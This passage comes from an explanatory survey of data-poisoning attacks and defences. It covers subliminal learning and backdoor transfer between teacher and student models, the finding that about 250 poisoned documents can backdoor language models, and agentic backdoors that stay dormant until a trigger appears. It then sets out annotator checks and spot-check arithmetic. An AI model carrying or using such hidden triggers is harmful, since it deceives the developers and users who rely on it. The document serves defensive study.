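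*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, without LoRA, so LoRA is not always necessary. It also reports weak effects between models with different starting parameters. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters, the order of their original training data or both, between 16% and 47% of students passed this test, and the median increase among those was between 0.8 and 6.0 points.

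To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only how often each number appeared. These sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In Pythia, then, much of the preference lies in how often each number appears across the whole dataset, which an annotator can't see by checking one answer at a time.

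A teacher model can sometimes pass on a backdoor, which is more harmful than a preference for cats. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. Its training data included the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next words or digits, which carry more information than the numbers alone. In the image experiment by Jha and colleagues, by contrast, an ordinary backdoor almost never passed from teacher to student. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that ordinary-looking text can pass a preference even between different families of models, but most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect weakened as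 the poisoned share fell.

### What perfect labels would prevent

A perfect annotator labels every example correctly but does not affect which examples an attacker adds. The table applies this to the attacks covered so far.

| Attack | Would perfect labels stop it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label flipping, including FLIP | Yes | The attack consists entirely of wrong labels |
| Malware altered so that engines pass it | Yes | The annotator would still mark it "malicious" |
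| Harmless apps with inactive malware added | Yes, if the annotator judges what the app does | The altered copies would be marked "benign" |
| Dishonest preference ratings | Only where one answer is clearly better | Honest raters disagree about the rest |
| Feature collision and MetaPoison | No | The altered dog is a dog |
| Triggers in harmless programs | No | The programs are harmless |
| Subliminal learning | No | The answers are acceptable |

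Perfect labels would also make some of the remaining attacks harder to carry out. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the labels can simply add the target itself to the training data with the wrong label. Without that control, their attacker needed 50 carefully altered images and knowledge of the network, and still failed in about 40% of trials.

Checking answers for correctness is not enough to prevent subliminal learning. Any three-digit numbers correctly answer a request for three-digit numbers, so even a perfect annotator would approve the ones the teacher model chose. Replacing them with numbers from an unrelated source would remove the teacher's influence, but the developer would then no longer be training on the teacher's answers.

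## How does the damage depend on the victim model?

Feature collision worked every time in one test on networks whose builders retrained only the last layer, but it failed completely on networks trained from scratch. A defender who knows their own model well might therefore be able to rule out some attacks and concentrate on the rest.

*The Path to Defence* (Chaalan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, builds on this idea. According to the abstract, there are so many attacks and variants that defenders look for a defence by trial and error. The survey proposes a characterising model, which describes how an attack depends on its victim, and a roadmap, which groups attacks into families with shared features and mathematics. Defenders would work out which families threaten their model and go straight to the defences that suit those families. The abstract mentions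 use cases that validate the roadmap, but gives no figures for how often it led to the right defence or how much time it saved. Other researchers' experiments are a better guide to whether the idea works.

### What the attacks in a family share

Surveys classify attacks differently. Goldblum and colleagues sort attacks that tamper only with training into eight groups, including feature collision, label flipping and bilevel optimisation. Zhao and colleagues use six groups, based on the algorithm that produces the poison. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge, how visible the wrong labels are, and how the victim trains its model.

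Grouping by mathematics can reveal weaknesses that two attacks share. The main term in feature collision's formula, ‖f(p) − f(t)‖², measures how far the features of the poisoned image p are from those of the target t. The hidden trigger backdoor, which Saha and others published in 2019, puts a visible patch on a photograph to get t̃ and minimises

‖f(p) − f(t̃)‖².

Both formulas contain f. If the victim's network computes different features, the distance that the attacker made small may be large again, and both attacks should fail for that reason. A survey sorted by the attacker's goal would still put them in different groups, because the first attack affects one image and the second affects any image with the patch.

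A third attack, convex polytope, also depends on f. It surrounds the target with several poisoned images p_j, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

f(t) ≈ Σ_j c_j f(p_j), with every c_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j c_j = 1.

If the last layer is linear, the target's score approximately equals the same weighted average of the poisoned images' scores. When training makes all of those scores positive, the target's score becomes positive too.

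### One attack on several victims

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested how much such attacks depend on the victim model. They recreated the published experiments for these three attacks and a fourth, the clean-label backdoor, then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials of each version. Under roughly the original conditions, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, convex polytope in 88%, the clean-label backdoor in 86% and the hidden trigger backdoor in 69%.

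Most of the changes made the attacks weaker. The hidden trigger backdoor's original victim was a variant of AlexNet, a design that few people still used. The attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% against the more common ResNet-18. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope had also left out data augmentation, the routine practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. With augmentation, feature collision succeeded in 51% of trials and convex polytope in 19%.

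The feature extractor mattered as well. Three of the attacks were designed for transfer learning, but the original tests had used overlapping sets of photographs to train the extractor and retrain the last layer. In practice, a builder would more likely download an extractor that someone else had trained on different data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used separate sets, every attack except convex polytope did worse.

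The attacks also relied on detailed knowledge of the victim's network. Feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden trigger backdoor all succeeded less than 20% of the time when that network had a different design from the one used to make the poison. Feature collision also depended on the exact target photograph, and mirroring the photograph reduced its success rate to 7%. An attacker would therefore struggle to use it to hide a car from cameras that may see it from either side.

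Some of the "clean-label" images would probably not have got past an annotator. In one example, feature collision had made a photograph of a cat unrecognisable. When the researchers limited the change to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in each colour of a pixel, every attack became less effective. A 92% success rate with unrecognisable photographs is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work against a company whose annotators look at each image.

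Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned using the poisoning rate to compare attacks. They kept the rate at 1% while changing the dataset's size, and found no consistent trend in the success rates. Feature collision did better than convex polytope at some dataset sizes and worse at others. Two papers that report results "at 1%" may therefore rank the same two attacks differently because one used more photographs.

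### A common benchmark

To make comparisons fairer, the researchers built a benchmark with fixed datasets, networks and limits on how much an attack could change an image. They added two newer attacks, bullseye polytope and Witches' Brew. The first is a later method related to convex polytope. The second matches gradients, the directions in which examples push the model's parameters during training.

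In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker poisoned 25 of 2,500 training images when the victim retrained only the last layer, and could poison 500 images when the victim trained the whole network from scratch. For TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the limit was 250 images in both settings. "Known" means that the attacker had the victim's feature extractor, and "unknown" means that the victim used a different kind of network.

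| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer, known | TinyImageNet, last layer, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
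| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

The CIFAR-10 results give some support to the idea of families. Attacks that target particular features almost never worked on networks trained from scratch, where the features are not fixed in advance. Witches' Brew, which targets the training process instead, succeeded about a quarter of the time. Bullseye polytope was very strong against a known feature extractor, but succeeded only a tenth as often against an unknown one.

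On TinyImageNet, however, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against a network trained from scratch. A defender who judged the attack by its family would not have expected this. One possible reason is that the attacker and the victim used the same type of network in this test, whereas the CIFAR-10 figure is an average over three types. The test also had just 25 trials, so 44% means 11 successes, three more than Witches' Brew.

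The benchmark first appeared in 2020 and covers only image classifiers and attacks known at the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the published methods posed no practical threat, but that some of the recent ones were concerning.

### Parameters that poison cannot reach

An indiscriminate attack succeeds only if training produces parameters that make the model perform badly. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) showed that a small amount of poison sometimes cannot lead to such parameters, however well the attacker designs it.

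Training can settle on a set of parameters w only if the gradients of the examples cancel out there. Let ḡ(w) be the average gradient of the clean examples at w, h̄(w) that of the poisoned ones, and λ the poisoning rate. The attacker needs

(1 − λ) ḡ(w) + λ h̄(w) = 0.

If the clean examples push the model away from w, the poisoned examples must together push back equally hard. How hard one example can push depends on the kind of model. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalises the squared error, an attacker can make an example push as hard as needed by giving it a large enough answer, so any poisoning rate above zero can be enough.

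Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, limits what each example can do. A poisoned example helps to hold the model at w only if w classifies it correctly, and training pushes weakly on examples that the model already gets right. Measured along the direction of w, this helpful push never exceeds about 0.28. If the clean examples push the other way with an average strength of c = w·ḡ(w), the attacker cannot reach w unless

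λ ≥ c / (c + 0.28).

For c = 0.028, that is a poisoning rate of about 9%.

The threshold is low for parameters close to those of the clean model, because the gradients from the clean data almost cancel there. A small shift in parameters will rarely ruin a classifier's overall accuracy, but it may change its answer on one borderline file. This fits experiments in which targeted attacks usually need far less poison than indiscriminate ones.

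Lu and colleagues use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to illustrate how difficult indiscriminate attacks are. An earlier attack added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. It reduced a neural network's accuracy only from 99.13% to 98.02%, although it changed the network's parameters by 74% of their original size. When researchers changed the parameters directly by only 50%, accuracy fell to 73.24%. The poison's larger change did less damage because it moved the parameters in a less harmful direction.

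The threshold assumes that the attacker can give poisoned examples any feature values. A malware author has to submit real files, so exceeding the threshold is still necessary but may not be enough for the attack to succeed. With a deep network, training may also converge to parameters other than w, even if the gradients cancel at w.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

If attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest language models would be the hardest to poison, because developers train them on the most text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew with model size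 from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed with model size. In their summary, Davies and Gal (2025) report that as few as 250 documents were enough, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share of the training data at 0.00016%. On the largest dataset, that would be about 416,000 tokens, or roughly 1,700 per document.

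A likely explanation is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding billions of them lowers the poisoning rate but gives the model almost no examples of how to behave when the trigger appears. Similarly, 13 wrong labels can still determine a nearest-neighbour classifier's answer on one file after a company adds thousands of dissimilar files. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would help the attacker further.

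The experiment used a very simple backdoor. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic-Led Study Finds 250 Poisoned Files Can Backdoor Large AI Models*, the trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". An attacker who wanted a model to write subtly insecure code for one company might need many more documents, and models larger than 13 billion parameters might respond differently. The 250-document result therefore applies to one kind of backdoor, and developers shouldn't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are safe.

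Researchers later planted triggers in *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French language models. The triggers made the models switch from English to French or German. Each trigger used 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times as many as 250. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time in models with 8 billion and 24 billion. The larger models were no less vulnerable, but the experiment cannot show whether 250 samples would have been enough.

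*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives how fast damage grows with the amount of poison, with different rates for different regimes. The experiments used language models of four sizes, with gibberish or French translations as poison. They set the poisoning rate as a share of tokens and measured the damage on clean text. These results concern a model's general performance, which may still depend on the poisoning rate even if a backdoor needs only a fixed number of documents.

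### A malware detector retrained every week

The same properties can help a security company decide which attacks to worry about first. Suppose its malware detector uses decision trees and a fixed list of file measurements. Every Monday the company adds 10,000 new files, discards the oldest 10,000 and retrains the detector from scratch on the latest 80,000.

Feature collision in its published form is a low priority because this detector has no neural network to compute features. Label spoofing and triggers in harmless programs are more worrying, since the attacker only needs to get files into the collection. When Severi's group added triggers to working Windows programs, decision trees resisted the attack better than a neural network did. That is some reason to prefer trees, though they still missed more than 40% of the malware samples with the trigger. Keeping the feature list secret may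 not help much, because the Bi-Iocane attack succeeded without any knowledge of the detector.

Weekly retraining affects how long the poison lasts. If an attacker gets 800 poisoned files into one week's collection, those files make up 1% of the training data for eight versions of the detector and then disappear. If the company never discarded old files, all 800 would remain, though their share would fall to 0.5% once the collection reached 160,000 files. The lower percentage would help only if the newer files contradicted the poison, for example by including correctly labelled malware with the same trigger.

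But retraining also gives the attacker more chances. An attacker who buys the product can scan their malware each Monday to see whether the latest poison worked, then adjust the next batch. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten weeks would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a feature that defeats one version of the poison may also defeat the next. Still, a company that tests each detector against a single batch of poison will underestimate an attacker who can keep trying.

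### A fine-tuned language model

Suppose a company downloads a public language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 10,000 of its own support conversations. An attacker can download the same starting model and use it to design the poison. The attacker then has much of the information that made bullseye polytope so effective against a known extractor. Those results were for photographs, so they only suggest that text attacks might benefit in the same way.

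If 250 of the 10,000 conversations are poisoned, the company could collect another 90,000 clean ones and reduce the poisoning rate from 2.5% to 0.25%, but this might not remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch. Preference ratings may be different, but Rando and Tramèr used a dataset of a single size, so their experiment can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned ratings mattered.

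The downloaded model might also already contain a backdoor, even if the company's own conversations are clean. Zhao and colleagues treat each stage of a language model's training as a separate opportunity for attack, and a labelling team usually sees the data from only one stage.

A company could run thousands of normal requests through a poisoned model and have no reason to suspect it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned the initial training data of models that write computer commands, then put the models through three further stages of training, including fine-tuning on examples. After each of these later stages, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's output on one set of ordinary requests without the trigger, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on another. They also performed ordinary tasks as well as unpoisoned models.

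The fine-tuning method may also matter, but results on LoRA and subliminal learning conflict, so switching methods would be an unreliable precaution.

### Attacks that are not on the map

The roadmap can save a defender work when the attack is already known and the defender has described their model correctly. Even then, researchers don't fully understand why poisoning attacks often work in the settings they were designed for, as Cinà (2023) notes in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*. In the benchmark, for example, a defender could not have predicted from bullseye polytope's family that the attack would do so well on TinyImageNet.

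An adaptive attacker, who designs the poison to get past a particular defence, poses a more basic problem. Suppose the company follows the roadmap's advice to remove outliers, training examples that lie far from the rest. The filter then becomes part of the training procedure, which makes the victim a different one, and the attacker can look for poison that works on it. Because the roadmap is public, the attacker can read it to find out which filter the company probably chose.

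Koh and others carried out an attack of this kind in 2018. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they knew which filter the victim used and placed their poisoned examples close to honest ones, so the filter did not treat them as outliers. The attack also relied heavily on knowing the training and test data, which most malware authors would not have, so the filter could still stop many of them. Schwarzschild and colleagues described adaptive attacks on image classifiers as relatively unexplored, so a defence's good results against older attacks may not predict how well it would work against one designed to defeat it.

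New attacks can also have goals that a catalogue doesn't cover. In his thesis, Cinà describes sponge poisoning, which makes a model use more energy and answer more slowly. A defender who checks only for wrong answers could miss it, because the model can stay accurate while draining a phone's battery.

A fair test of the roadmap would use attacks published after its families were drawn up, such as subliminal learning, which researchers reported in 2025. It resembles FLIP mathematically because in both attacks ordinary-looking training data push the victim's parameters towards those of another model. A defender who noticed the resemblance could have guessed that subliminal learning would work best when both models started from the same parameters, as most of the experiments found. But the resemblance would also have given them reason to correct the labels, which stops FLIP but does nothing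 against subliminal learning.

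## What do checks on annotators and spot checks catch?

Correcting the labels stops label flipping whatever model the company trains, even if the company doesn't know what the attacker wants. Most companies that buy or produce labels already have some way to find bad ones. They test annotators on items with known answers, compare annotators with one another, or ask an expert to review a sample. These checks work well on careless annotators, but someone who deliberately mislabels a few chosen items can pass nearly all of them.

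Suppose a skilled analyst is given 1,000 files to label, 50 of them malicious. Normally, she would recognise 45 of the 50 and wrongly mark five harmless files "malicious". But a criminal pays her to protect one malware family, which accounts for two of the 50 files. She would have recognised both, but she labels them "benign" and labels the rest honestly.

### Gold questions

Gold questions are items with known answers that a company mixes into the ordinary work to score each annotator. Twenty questions are enough to expose someone who clicks at random. With two possible labels, a guesser has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right, while an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance.

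The method assumes that people treat gold questions like any other item, and that their mistakes on these questions resemble their mistakes elsewhere. It also needs questions with one right answer. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, note that this rules out tasks such as translating a paragraph, where several answers are equally good. They add that gold questions may fail when students who grade one another's work collude to raise their marks.

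If the company draws 20 gold questions at random from the same mix of files, there is a 3.9% chance that at least one belongs to the protected family. Even then, the bribed analyst would lose one point out of 20. Ten gold questions about that family would expose her at once, provided she didn't recognise them as a test. But the company doesn't know which family to ask about, and asking ten questions about each of 500 families would take 5,000 files whose labels it is sure of.

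### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Comparing annotators with one another doesn't require knowing the correct labels. The simplest measure is the share of items that two annotators label the same way, but this can be high even if neither examines the items. If two analysts each mark a random 5% of files "malicious" without opening them, they still agree on average on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of files, because both call almost everything benign.

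Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two people who label independently at their usual rates, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the analyst works honestly, she and an equally good colleague agree on about 98% of files, which gives a kappa of (0.980 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.79. When she protects the family, their agreement falls to 97.8% and kappa to 0.76. Kappa typically varies by about 0.05 between samples of this size, so her manager would have no reason to investigate the drop.

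Two people who copy each other, or who accept the same wrong suggestions from a tool such as LANCE, can still reach a kappa of 1.

### Majority votes

Many companies have several people label each item and keep the most common answer. If three analysts each miss 10% of malware independently, the majority label is wrong for only 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 2.8% of malware, because at least two analysts must miss the same file. With five analysts, the figure is 0.9%.

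If one of the three is the bribed analyst, a file from the protected family gets the wrong label whenever either of her colleagues misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The vote still overrules her about four times out of five, which makes it a much better defence than gold questions or kappa, though it triples the cost of labelling. If the family is harder to recognise and her colleagues each miss 40% of it, the wrong label wins 64% of the time.

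### The Dawid-Skene model

A plain vote counts everyone equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their answers accordingly, without any known answers. Let π_j(a, b) be the probability that annotator j answers b when the correct label is a. If the annotators give the answers b_1, b_2 and so on, the probability that the correct label is a is proportional to

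P(a) × Π_j π_j(a, b_j),

where P(a) is the share of all items with that label. Neither the reliabilities nor the correct labels are known at the start, so the usual method alternates between them. It takes the majority labels as correct and counts each annotator's errors, then uses those error rates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

This works well against a careless annotator. If someone answers at random, their answers don't depend on the correct label, so they cancel out of the formula. The model can even learn from someone who always gives the opposite of the correct label.

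The model, however, assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that each annotator's error rate is the same for all items that share a correct label. The bribed analyst breaks the second assumption. The model estimates that she recognises 86% of malware, down from 90%, when she now recognises none of one malware family and about as much of the rest as before.

| Measure | Working honestly | Protecting one family |
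| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels out of 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Agreement with a colleague | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Malware recognised | 90% | 86% |
| Protected family recognised | 100% | 0% |

Weighting can also give a dishonest annotator more power than a plain vote would. In the simpler one-coin model, each annotator has a single accuracy p for all items, and each vote has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). At 98.8% accuracy, the bribed analyst's vote has a weight of 4.41. A colleague who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, so the analyst can narrowly outvote two such colleagues on the files she targets. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes this strategy, in which attackers answer some tasks reliably to keep a good score and give wrong answers on the tasks they target.

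### Careless workers on Reddit posts

*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026), a study of political opinion, shows what these checks can do against careless workers. The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, to label Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Eight workers labelled each post, and the researchers kept the majority label. They measured agreement as the share of labels that matched the majority.

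In small trials, agreement reached 0.798 under the best arrangement. In the first two full batches, of 1,000 posts each, it reached only 0.746 and 0.710. When the researchers looked through the labels, they found a few prolific workers who had apparently not read the posts. These workers had met the entry requirements of at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. Approval rates are a weak filter because employers hesitate to reject bad work for fear of bad reviews from workers.

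The researchers then calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven. They removed those who matched it less than 25% of the time and had the affected posts relabelled. Agreement rose to 0.866 in the first batch and 0.908 in the second.

Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had removed the people who disagreed most. The figures also leave out posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. Over all posts, agreement rose from 0.671 to 0.757 in the first batch and from 0.597 to 0.716 in the second, still a clear improvement. But the five-vote rule excluded more posts after the clean-up than before, including 67.5% of the second batch, so the 0.908 describes less than a third of that batch. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they could measure agreement but not accuracy.

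The 25% rule also misses some obvious cheats. In the final dataset, 77.9% of posts carry the label "neither", 17.7% "anti-Brexit" and 4.5% "pro-Brexit". Going by these shares, a worker who answered either only "pro-Brexit" or only "anti-Brexit" would fall below 25%. A worker who picked one of the three labels at random would match the majority about a third of the time and stay. One who always answered "neither" would match it on roughly 78% of posts, well above the 50% that the researchers later required for their list of trusted workers. Calculating Cohen's kappa would reveal this worker, because someone who gives the same answer every time agrees with others as often as chance predicts and scores zero.

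Stricter entry requirements left work unfinished. Rizoiu and colleagues tried an unpaid test of ten posts, and 11 of the 47 workers who took it passed with a score of at least 80%. Workers then completed only 20 of the 1,600 tasks. Restricting the work to people in the UK raised agreement to 0.842, but the batches were still not completed.

A dishonest worker could do more damage than the careless ones and keep a good score. Such a worker could label honestly except for answering "neither" on every pro-Brexit post. These posts are rare, and honest workers match the majority on only 72% of them, so the worker's overall score would fall only from about 80% to 77%. One worker in eight can't usually change the label. But before the researchers dropped the disputed posts, only 62% of the labels on pro-Brexit posts matched the majority, or about five votes in eight. With two such workers, these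 posts would get fewer than four pro-Brexit votes on average, and many would be dropped from the dataset or labelled "neither".

### Annotators who collude

How often colluding annotators get to decide a label depends on how many there are and how the company assigns the work. If a share q of all annotators work together and the company draws three people at random for each item, the group wins the vote when at least two of the three belong to it. The probability is

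3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

At q = 10%, that is 2.8%, the same as the earlier figure for honest analysts who miss 10% of malware, because the calculation is the same. The table also covers items that honest annotators label wrongly 10% of the time. Their errors sometimes give the group the vote it lacks.

| Share of annotators who collude | Three per item | Five per item | Three per item, with honest errors |
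| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 57.5% |

If the group attacks every file in a dataset of 80,000, it would get about 2,240 wrong labels accepted, or 2.8%. That is a high poisoning rate compared with those in the FLIP experiments, but the group can't choose which files it wins. An attacker had to flip 13 particular labels out of 25 to mislead the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier. A group with a 2.8% chance of winning each vote has less than one chance in a trillion of doing that.

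Random assignment matters as much as the vote. If annotators can pick their own items, two members of the group can choose the same 13 files and win every vote. One person can also make up a large share of the annotators by using many accounts.

Colluders can also distort numerical labels. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) gives the example of a company that asks workers to score documents from −100 to 100, then combines the scores for each document into one value. If malicious workers supplied a tenth of the scores for each document, they could move a plain average by at most 20 points. They could move the result further if the company weighted workers by estimated reliability and the malicious workers had earned a high weight.

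### What the stronger guarantees require

Researchers have designed methods specifically to detect dishonest annotators. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) give each worker a penalty when workers disagree about an item. If four workers mark an item "malicious" and one marks it "benign", each of the four gets a penalty of 1/4 and the fifth gets a penalty of 1. A worker who is often the only one to choose a label gets a high average penalty, and the company can discard their labels.

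They tried this and a related method on five real datasets, combined with six ways of merging labels. Removing up to ten workers raised accuracy by 9.8% on average. This is better evidence than the rise in agreement on the Reddit posts, because accuracy measures how many labels were correct. But the datasets came from ordinary crowd work, so the result mostly concerns unreliable workers and may not carry over to an organised group.

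The penalties work only if most workers are honest and the honest workers are right often enough. Jagabathula and colleagues show that, in the simple case where adversaries give every item the same label, the share of honest workers multiplied by their average accuracy must exceed one half. If honest workers are right 80% of the time, they must make up more than 62.5% of the workforce. The required share rises when the adversaries' chosen label is correct for more of the items, just as a worker who always answers "neither" is harder to spot when most posts are neither.

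They also prove how much damage colluders can do if they know the honest workers' answers. If every honest worker is always right and each item gets five honest labels, six colluders who label every item wrongly can defeat both the majority vote and the usual Dawid-Skene procedure on the whole dataset. This holds even with 1,000 honest workers, because only the labels on each item matter. Limiting how many items each account may label would prevent this, unless the colluders could open more accounts.

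*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents a method that can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly. But no method that uses only the labels can handle every group of colluders as large as the honest group. In the simplest case, one adversary reverses every answer given by one honest worker. Each item then has one vote for each label, and nothing in the data shows which worker is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues extend this argument to larger groups, and show that colluders can sometimes make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest workers.

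The solution is to add information from outside the crowd. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a collection using ratings from a crowd. Most of the raters may be dishonest, and the dishonest ones may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large cluster. If they make up a share α of the crowd, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. The manager personally rates a few randomly chosen items and trusts the cluster that agrees best with those ratings.

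The method has several requirements. The manager must assign items at random, and the reliable raters must make their errors independently. The manager must also rate the items after everyone else has finished, so that the dishonest raters cannot adapt to the manager's answers. For a small enough loss of quality ε, when the manager wants the best share β of the items, the number of ratings needed from each worker grows as

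1 / (β α³ ε⁴),

and the number needed from the manager grows roughly as 1 / (β ε²). Neither depends on the size of the crowd. But if half the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best tenth of the items, and the acceptable loss is 0.1, the first formula gives 800,000 ratings per worker, before a constant factor. The second gives 1,000 ratings by the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the figure for workers is probably higher than necessary, so it should not put anyone off the general approach, but the guarantee is a long way from a working procedure.

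The guarantee also applies to average quality. An attacker who needs only a few wrong items can fit them within the permitted loss.

### Spot checks

In a spot check, an expert reviews a random sample of the finished labels. Let p be the poisoning rate, r the chance that the reviewer recognises a poisoned item when they see one, and n the number of items in the sample. Each item leads to a find with probability pr, so the chance of at least one find is

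1 − (1 − pr)^n.

The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of one find.

| Poisoning rate | Reviewer recognises all poison (r = 1) | Reviewer recognises 40% (r = 0.4) | Reviewer recognises none (r = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 99 | 249 | No sample is large enough |
| 1% | 299 | 748 | No sample is large enough |
| 0.06% | 4,992 | 12,481 | No sample is large enough |

At 3%, the highest poisoning rate in the FLIP experiments, an expert who judges 20 files an hour would need about five hours to review the required 99 files. At 0.06%, the rate per target in the strongest Bi-Iocane attack, the same expert would need about 250 hours. The last column applies to triggers in harmless programs and other clean-label attacks, because the reviewer finds every label correct.

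A human reviewer's r can be far below 1, although people often assume it is close to 1. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people correctly recognised AI-generated texts only 40.45% of the time, though judging malware is a different skill. The value of r also depends on where the reviewer gets their information. If antivirus engines missed a disguised piece of malware, r is close to zero when the reviewer looks up the same engines' verdicts the next day, but it may be high when the reviewer runs the file and watches what it does.

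A reviewer can also find poisoned files in a spot check without recognising the attack. In a dataset of 80,000 files, a poisoning rate of 0.06% means 48 poisoned files. A sample of 4,992 would contain three of them on average, leaving the other 45 in the training data. If 1% of the labels are wrong by accident, the sample would also contain about 50 accidental errors. The reviewer would probably correct all 53 or so wrong labels and blame carelessness, unless the three poisoned ones had something obvious in common.

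A sample with no wrong labels does at least limit how much poison there is likely to be. If a reviewer checks n items and finds nothing, the company can be 95% confident that pr, the poisoned share times the share of poison the reviewer recognises, is below about 3/n. For 1,000 clean labels, that limit is 0.3%. A set of 80,000 files could then contain up to 240 poisoned files if the reviewer recognises all poison, or 600 if the reviewer recognises 40% of it. Both numbers are far above the five copies that turned two detectors against TikTok in every run. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make a similar point about checking a model's predictions, where random audits put a probable ceiling on the share that are under attack.

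### Choosing where to look

A company can find poison with much less work if it knows where the poison is likely to be. Suppose all 48 poisoned files came from newly opened accounts, which supplied 4,000 of the 80,000 files. Then 1.2% of those 4,000 files are poisoned, and a reviewer who recognises every poisoned file has a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking 249 of them at random. Sampling from all 80,000 files, the same reviewer would have to check almost 5,000 for the same chance.

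Concentrating reviews on risky sources can fail if the company misjudges which sources are risky, or if the attacker learns which ones get less attention. If the company reviews 400 files from new accounts and 100 chosen at random from the whole dataset, it has a 99% chance of finding poison that came from new accounts. But if the attacker used older accounts, only the 100 random files can reveal it, and the chance drops to about 6%. Choosing all 500 files at random would give a 26% chance in either case. A sensible plan is to review mostly files from risky sources and keep some random checks everywhere, including on trusted annotators.

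Malware families should be checked in the same way as sources. The bribed analyst mislabelled only two files, 0.2% of her total, but they were every file she had from one family. If a second expert reviews ten randomly chosen files that she marked "benign", the chance of finding either mislabelled file is about 2%. If the company instead rechecks every file that a sandbox or a later scan links to a known family, it finds both.

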